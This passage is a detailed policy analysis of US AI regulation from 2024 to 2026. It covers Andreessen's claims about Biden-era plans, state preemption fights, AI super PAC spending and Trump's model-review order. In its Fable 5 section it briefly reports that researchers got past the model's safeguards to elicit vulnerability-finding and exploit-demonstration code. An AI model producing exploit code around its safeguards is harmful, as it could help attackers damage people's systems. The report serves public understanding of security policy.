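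Sullivan's later description of good AI policy fits this reading closely. In a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said the technology was too uncertain for anyone to dictate detailed rules in advance. He wanted the government to prepare a set of tools and later consult Silicon Valley in deciding whether to use them. He listed the concentration of wealth and power among very few people as one of AI's economic dangers.

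Sullivan also said that as national security adviser he had met the heads of all the frontier AI laboratories, as well as investors, academics and technologists who doubted that AI would advance so quickly. He didn't mention meeting Andreessen, but his statement doesn't rule it out. Sullivan said all of this after the account had become famous, when he had good reason to sound open-minded. He might also have expressed his worry about concentrated power differently in a private meeting in May 2024.

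### The homeland security board

If officials had settled on two or three companies, the administration's later actions might show some trace of it. This test is imperfect, since Andreessen says the agenda was partly for a second term, which never came, and Biden left the race about two months after the meetings. Still, his administration made several important decisions about AI in 2024 and January 2025, and a few of them favored large companies.

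The strongest public evidence for Andreessen's account is the membership of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, announced shortly before the founders' trip. Thirteen of the 22 members were company chief executives, and five of those ran businesses that developed or sold leading AI models: Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google and Adam Selipsky of Amazon's cloud division. The chief executives of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also had seats.

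Axios' *Startups and VCs step up their DC game* (2024) reports that Martin Casado and Katherine Boyle, both partners at a16z, wrote the firm's op-ed against the board. In the piece, which ran in the Wall Street Journal in mid-May, they said large companies were "vying to control nascent technologies through regulation". Andreessen's meetings took place that same month, so the board would have been a recent example for him of whom the White House listened to.

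But the board could only advise, and its membership doesn't fit a plan for two or three companies well. It included the heads of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the weapons maker Northrop Grumman, because its subject was AI in critical infrastructure. It also had a governor, a mayor, civil rights leaders and academics. Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Meta, one of the largest companies in AI.

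The Axios article also reports comments from Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs. He said his biggest disappointment with a new Senate plan for AI was how little attention it paid to open source, and that the firm was not yet pushing for any specific legislation. If Andreessen had just learned that the government meant to abolish AI startups, this was a mild response. However, the meetings may have taken place later in May, and a lobbyist might not want to repeat a private conversation to a reporter.

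### The national security memorandum

Biden signed his national security memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024, twelve days before an election that Harris could still have won, so it is a reasonable place to look for plans that officials expected to carry into the next term. It told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also told the AI Safety Institute to seek developers' voluntary cooperation in testing at least two frontier models before their release. The memorandum did not create a licensing system or limit the number of companies that could build such models.

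Its provisions on startups are evidence against Andreessen's account. It told agencies to look for ways to simplify purchasing so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete for government work, which would have addressed one of the complaints in the Little Tech Agenda. Anyone planning to abolish AI startups would have had no reason to make it easier for them to win contracts.

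The memorandum did bring the government closer to the leading laboratories. Buchanan told Klein it was meant to signal that the government wanted to help them protect their models from foreign spies. He worried that valuable techniques were leaking through hacking and talk at San Francisco house parties. An investor thinking about competition might have heard an offer to protect a few companies from espionage as something like the "cocoon" that Andreessen described to Weiss, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

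The memorandum had a classified annex, so the public text cannot rule out every secret instruction. But Trump's officials could read the annex. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, yet Buchanan said in March 2025 that he had not repealed the memorandum, and Sullivan said the same more than six months after leaving office. If the memorandum or its annex had contained a plan to hand AI to a few favored companies, it is hard to see why Trump would have left it in force.

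### The January 2025 export rule

A week before Trump's inauguration, the Commerce Department announced worldwide export controls on advanced AI chips and models, usually called the AI diffusion rule. Albergotti names Buchanan as one of its key architects. The rule put countries into three groups. Companies could ship chips fairly freely to 18 close allies, and hardly at all to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, each had a limit on how much computing power they could import.

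Here the rule clearly favored the largest cloud companies. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for a special status that let it build data centers in most of the world without a separate license for each shipment. It had to meet strict security standards and spread its computing power according to fixed percentages. For an American company with a million advanced chips, these came to:

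- at least 500,000 in the United States;
- at most 250,000 outside the United States and the 18 allies;
- at most 70,000 in any one country outside that group.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google could plan on that scale. A small cloud company could apply too, but it would have had to pay for the same security with far less revenue. The rule therefore created the fixed-cost problem that Andreessen described in 2023. But it would have barely affected startups that trained their models in the United States, because it did not limit domestic purchases. It also let foreign buyers import about 1,700 chips a year outside the national limits, which would have been enough for most universities and small companies.

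Large companies objected to the rule. Oracle, which runs a big cloud business, and Nvidia both attacked it in public. Brad Smith of Microsoft asked Trump in February 2025 to remove the limits on the middle group of countries. Klein told Buchanan that AI companies generally wanted export controls while chip companies did not, so some developers may have been happier with the rule than the cloud companies were. Buchanan gave national security as the reason. He wanted to slow China down and thought that was worth some lost sales.

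The rule's treatment of models is harder to reconcile with Andreessen's account. Commerce required licenses to export model weights for the first time, but only for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not restrict open weights, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a more powerful model.

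Andreessen says officials told him in May 2024 that the days of releasing code on the internet were over, but the Biden administration did not adopt that policy. In the NTIA report of July 2024, it declined to recommend restrictions on open weights. Its strictest rule on AI models, written in January 2025, did not restrict open publication. Officials may have changed their minds, or the people who spoke to Andreessen may have lost an internal argument. Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its main requirements.

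### Sacks and the officials who joined Anthropic

When Sacks endorsed Andreessen's account on March 1, 2026, he added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. Two days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to drop the company, angry that it wanted to limit how the military used its models. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that the post drew nearly 60 million views. The group went further than Sacks and wrote that Anthropic had hired the officials behind the agenda Andreessen described. Andreessen has never publicly identified those officials, so neither Sacks nor MRC can show that Anthropic hired them.

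Sacks was right that several important people went to Anthropic. By the end of May 2025, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra had joined the company, and Buchanan was already advising it. Chhabra had coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and led its work on export controls, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Albergotti reports that Trump's staff were already complaining about these hires in May 2025, because Anthropic was lobbying against a bill they supported. He adds that Anthropic employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans, too.

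Other AI companies also hired from the Biden administration. The Revolving Door Project, a group that opposes corporate influence on government, searched for senior Biden officials who had moved to AI companies, their lobbyists or their investors. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had found 98 by August 3, 2026. Its newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), published nine days later, counted 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. Anthropic's share was about one in seven. If hiring Biden officials were proof of a secret bargain, OpenAI would be a likelier partner than Anthropic. However, the count covers officials of every kind, while Sacks was talking about AI staff, and Anthropic may have hired a larger share of those.

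The people who matter most to Andreessen's account went in different directions:

| Former official | Role under Biden | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Buchanan | White House adviser on AI | Adviser to Anthropic |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the AI Safety Institute | Anthropic |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator, National Security Council | Head of national security policy, Anthropic |
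| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser | Professor at Harvard |
| Gina Raimondo | Commerce secretary | Co-leader of RAISE US, a nonprofit that works with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Anne Neuberger | Deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology | Partner at a16z |

Buchanan is the best example for Sacks's argument, because he met Andreessen, worked on the disputed policies and later advised Anthropic. Advising the company might make him more sympathetic to it when he looks back on those policies, but it cannot show what he or anyone else said in May 2024, many months earlier. People who worry about the dangers of AI also tend to take jobs at Anthropic, which was founded on that worry, so officials' moves there would be unsurprising even if none of them had ever mentioned two or three companies.

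Neuberger's career shows that a later job proves little. Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs* (2026) reports that she had worked on Biden's AI order, became a part-time adviser to a16z in the summer of 2025 and joined the firm full-time in June 2026. She implied that she had not fully supported the order because it focused on AI's risks and neglected its benefits. Horowitz played down her part in the order and said the firm had regularly worked with her on national security while she was in government.

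That makes it harder to believe that a16z faced a uniformly hostile White House. Neuberger was a senior member of Sullivan's staff in the spring of 2024 and now works for the two men who tell the story, so she is better placed than most to say whether officials ever planned to limit AI to two or three companies. The Axios report includes her doubts about the order, but nothing from her about such a plan.

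## 2025 and 2026: state preemption, campaign money and model reviews under Trump

Trump revoked the Biden AI order on January 20, 2025, as the Republican platform had promised, ending the reporting duty for large models. Three days later he signed his own order, directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's, according to the passage reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Biden's order had not made companies run tests, so Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* overstates the change when it says the new order "effectively ended safety testing requirements".

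The Trump administration was now making the argument Andreessen had made in 2023. Vice President Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. Sacks spoke of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had always been voluntary.

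a16z also had former colleagues in the administration. Sriram Krishnan, who had been a general partner, became a White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, a managing partner, became head of the government's personnel office. Birnbaum and Seddiq's description of the firm as a key adviser to the White House and to Republican congressional staff fits these appointments. It is the kind of access that a16z had complained OpenAI and Google enjoyed under Biden.

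It is harder to say how much the firm changed policy. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that praised open-weight models, partly because startups can use them without depending on the developer of a closed model. a16z had made the same argument for years, but so had Meta and IBM. Trump and the firm also mostly agreed on AI until 2026, so he might have adopted the same policies without its advice.

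### Attempts to block state laws

With Biden's order gone, most of the AI rules that a16z disliked were state laws. The firm wanted preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that provision. That autumn, Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but they gave up in early December.

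On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on the list. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so he asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. Platformer cites an Axios report that in the spring of 2026 officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills.

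The case for preemption follows from the fixed-cost argument. Suppose 20 states pass different AI laws, each costing a company $100,000 a year. A startup with a yearly budget of $10 million would spend 20% of it on compliance, but only 1% under a single federal law with the same cost. For a company with a budget of $100 billion, either expense would be negligible. Differing state laws could therefore hurt startups even if each law were reasonable.

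The best-known state laws on frontier models mostly do not apply to startups, although the example assumes they do. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Blocking these two laws would mainly save money for large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, because a ten-person startup would have almost no compliance costs under either.

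Colorado's 2024 law on AI in hiring, lending and other important decisions is a better example for a16z. As passed, it put duties on developers of any size, and exempted only small companies that used such systems from some of the requirements. But the law regulates uses of AI, which is what a16z says regulation should do.

The large companies disagreed about preemption. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes their positions that August. OpenAI wanted one federal standard to replace state laws. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed getting California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws first and then asking Congress to adopt the result. Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong. If Lehane's plan worked, the similar state laws would remove much of the patchwork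 without preemption.

### The firm's own federal proposal

In December 2025, a16z published a roadmap for federal AI legislation that proposed what should replace Biden's order, a question the Little Tech Agenda had not addressed. a16z asked Congress to punish harmful uses of AI, protect children, deal with catastrophic cyber and national security risks, and set a national standard for what developers disclose about their models. Under the plan, Congress would govern how companies build models, and states would keep the power to police harmful uses within their borders. a16z also called for public investment in AI research, infrastructure and training.

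The roadmap accepts some regulation, since it says that model developers should owe the public some information. It also gives states a meaningful role, because most complaints about AI, such as unfair loan decisions and deceptive chatbots, concern how AI is used.

Startups would benefit from a single set of rules, and from public computing power if Congress paid for enough of it. But a single set of rules would help every company that operates nationally. A plan aimed only at protecting small companies could have let states keep rules that apply above a high revenue threshold, like those in SB 53. The firm has a reason not to propose this, since it objects to states regulating model development at all, whatever the developer's size. That objection is about who should govern AI, so it would stand even if every state law exempted startups.

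### Leading the Future

In August 2025 the founders, whose political spending had gone mostly to crypto, turned to AI. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started with about $100 million. The network supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, though some of this may be the firm's money, as with the 2024 donation totals. The combined $50 million is more than six times what they are known to have given Trump's side in 2024.

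Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. OpenAI is one of the companies Andreessen's cartel theory was about, and a16z owns part of it, so the network does not simply represent startups against incumbents. The opposing network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Both networks have one arm for each party. Much of the campaign was a contest between the two leading AI developers and their supporters, and both developers could afford to comply with any of the state laws in dispute.

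Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the super PACs backed by OpenAI and a16z figures aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Their main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him before the Democratic primary in June 2026, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

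That was a victory for Leading the Future, but a doubtful one for its cause, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores lost with almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so the spending may not have decided the race. He said afterward that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The campaign grew out of the Little Tech argument, so it was odd that it spent the most against a sponsor of a law that left startups alone. The donors could answer that state laws tend to expand, and that defeating one sponsor discourages others.

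Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays the main figures from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million concerning Bores. The Bores figure is slightly less than the sum of Stan's two numbers, but either way his primary took about two-fifths of the money. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had also passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke federal disclosure rules.

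In one close race in November, for the Senate in South Carolina, two of the network's super PACs put $4.8 million behind the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in total on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

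Other totals are less informative about AI because they combine it with crypto. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. White's later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), adds that they were unbeaten elsewhere, but only in races they were always going to win. Her tracker puts the AI groups' spending at $79 million, less than a third of the total. Those groups had mostly avoided close races, so most of the losses were crypto's.

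The results are also poor evidence of what voters thought about AI rules. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost their close races, including those Public First supported, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. Voters were clearer about data centers, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The election does show that a lot of money did not buy the industry a friendlier Congress. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

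### The order Trump would not sign, and the one he did

By then the administration had restricted the release of AI models in a way Biden never had. The change began with Mythos, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to about 50 companies in the spring of 2026 so they could fix their systems first, and the White House opposed a plan to expand the group to 120. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done under Biden.

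Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order on such reviews. Kevin Hassett, head of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval process. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, and technology executives were already traveling to Washington for the ceremony. The draft would have let companies voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. But Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, called Trump to object, and so did Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Trump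 postponed the signing that day and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Sacks worried that a voluntary review would turn into a license in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. a16z had said much the same about Biden's reporting duty. This time the critics persuaded the president, at least for a while, but within two weeks, on June 2, Trump signed a revised version.

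Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the signed order nearly identical to the shelved version. The review period fell from 90 days to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, adds that some in the industry had wanted 14 days and that the final text added the commerce secretary to the consultations. If a model stays competitive for six months, a 90-day review takes up half that time and a 30-day review a sixth. The real delay could be shorter, since officials can test a model while its developer is still testing it.

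In the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told agencies to do the following within 60 days:

- develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model";
- design a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners.

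The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. Section 3(c) says that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for AI models, so it does not limit any power the government has under other laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had criticized Biden for making AI policy by decree, also criticized this order and wrote of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Senator Bernie Sanders complained that a voluntary order would do almost nothing to protect people.

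### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers against Anthropic, which had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

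Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It objected that no developer can prevent every such "jailbreak", and that applying this standard industry-wide would stop nearly all new releases.

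The legal basis was uncertain. Export controls govern what Americans send abroad or share with foreigners, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that nobody had settled whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything. When a user abroad prompts a model, its weights stay on the developer's servers. If the answer is an export, Commerce can control almost any online AI service without relying on a new law or the June order.

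The episode ended after Anthropic changed its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that even its much weaker Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests.

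On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the decision. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with tests, and computing power for joint research. It described these as extensions of existing work, but announced them in the same post as the end of the controls.

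Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which wanted to show that the directive was a mistake. The government may have had evidence it did not share. But if the weaker models could do the same thing, a rule based on capability would have covered them too, and Commerce left them on the market. Kahn had noticed a similar difference in treatment in May. The government had not examined OpenAI's plans to expand access as closely as Anthropic's, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was by then almost as capable as the first Mythos model.

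### The limits on GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science policy, wanted OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

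OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Altman had told employees the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI put it more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), saying that it had shared the participants' names with the government. It said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" and complained that limited access kept the best tools from developers, companies and the people who defend computer systems.

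Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI called its limits voluntary, while Anthropic had received an order. The two differ legally, but the difference may not have felt large to OpenAI, which got the request less than two weeks after Anthropic, its main rival, had lost its best model overnight. OpenAI said it was cooperating because that was the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it did not feel free to release the model as it wished.

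After more tests by CAISI and meetings with officials, OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official added that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies, but these statements are hard to reconcile with the events of June.

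The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August. On August 4 representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review it. 高 reports that officials told them the reviews would not apply to open-weight models for the time being, and that only the companies at the meeting would learn the details. Five Democratic senators had written to ask what standards the government was using. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text was still secret. In October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

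### A license without published rules

Dean Ball, who had helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan, was one of the sharpest critics of this approach. In *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026), published four days after the Fable directive, he asks readers to imagine a United States with a large drug industry but no Food and Drug Administration. Officials boast that the country, unlike others, does not license drugs. Then a company warns of a danger in one of its products, and the government has no procedure for deciding what to do. Ball argues that a government in this position ends up licensing products anyway, but without published standards.

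The comparison is useful because drug licensing has rules for how the decision is made. The company knows in advance that it must show its drug is safe and effective. The agency works to target dates, has to explain a refusal, and can be taken to court. On June 12, Anthropic had no published test to pass, no deadline for a decision and, at first, no reasons. A drug company would find a secret standard much more worrying than a strict one, since it could not design its trials to meet a standard it had not seen.

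The Fable 5 directive was more like a product recall than a license, because Anthropic had already put the model on sale without asking anyone. The GPT-5.6 release was closer to licensing, because officials chose the first customers and OpenAI waited for them before going further. The White House can reply that OpenAI had no legal duty to wait and that both episodes ended within three weeks. That reply is weaker because the administration has not said what it would do to a company that refused.

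Ball, an architect of Trump's deregulation, and Anthropic, which Trump's allies had accused of regulatory capture, raised nearly the same objection. Neither argued that the government should ignore dangerous models. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### What a16z had feared from Biden

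In May, before the order or either restriction, Techdirt argued in an opinion piece that Trump's plans were everything Andreessen and Horowitz claimed to hate about Biden's, "only worse". The piece emphasizes the irony, while the table compares what each administration actually did.

| What a16z feared | What Biden adopted | What Trump's administration did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government control of large AI companies | Reports on large models and computing clusters | Cut off foreign users of one company's models and approved another's first customers |
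| Only two or three companies left | No limit on the number | No limit on the number |
| No future for AI startups | Reports only above a high compute threshold | No ban, and no published exemption for startups |
| An end to open models | A study that recommended no restrictions | Left open-weight models out of the reviews for the time being |
| Secrecy, as with Cold War physics | A public threshold | A classified threshold and an unpublished framework |
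| A threshold that officials can lower | The Commerce Department could change it | The National Security Agency can change it |
| Too many agencies with unclear roles | Work for more than a dozen agencies | Three officials share the lead, with no one in overall charge |
| Better access for big companies | An advisory board without startups | A closed meeting with more than ten companies, most of them giants |

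Trump's administration imposed far more control and secrecy on AI than Biden's did, and came closer to the "cocoon" Andreessen described to Bari Weiss. Biden never withdrew a model from the market or picked a company's customers. Trump's policy on open models was as permissive as Biden's, and neither president tried to limit the industry to two or three companies.

Startups were affected mainly as customers. Any that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model without warning, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. The preview of GPT-5.6 gave about 20 companies a 13-day head start. That is a small advantage, but if every important release begins this way, companies that officials know and trust will regularly get new tools before unknown ones do. Early access has a good reason in cybersecurity, since defenders need time to repair their systems before attackers get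 the same model, and the advantage to incumbents would be a side effect.

A startup could also come under review as a developer. Trump's threshold depends on what a model can do, whereas Biden's depended on how much computing power went into it. If a startup used clever methods to train a closed model that was very good at hacking, the National Security Agency could decide that the model was covered, however little the training had cost. This is a more sensible way to find dangerous models, but it protects small companies less.

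Horowitz had advised regulating only after something happens, and in one respect the 2026 reviews fit that advice better than Biden's order did. By the spring of 2026, models could find and exploit serious software flaws, so officials were responding to an ability that companies had demonstrated. But the administration had spent its first year dismissing such dangers, and when one appeared it had no published procedure and had to improvise, using export controls. Waiting for evidence had led to the unpredictable kind of government power that a16z had warned about.

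### What the firm said

Andreessen's known comments on Trump's AI policy predate the June order, the Fable directive and the limits on GPT-5.6, so they are not a defense of those restrictions. Techdirt reported in early May that he had recently said on podcasts how happy he was that Biden's "ruinous" attacks on AI were gone and unlikely to return.

Kahn does not name Andreessen or Horowitz among the people who lobbied against the May draft. Musk and Zuckerberg, who both called Trump, had ties to Andreessen and Horowitz through xAI and Meta. But Musk and Zuckerberg also had their own AI companies to protect, which was reason enough to call without prompting from a16z.

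In July 2026, Brad Smith of Microsoft, who had signed the November 2024 statement on startups with Andreessen and Horowitz, criticized Washington's AI policy to Fortune as "regulation without transparent or complete rules".
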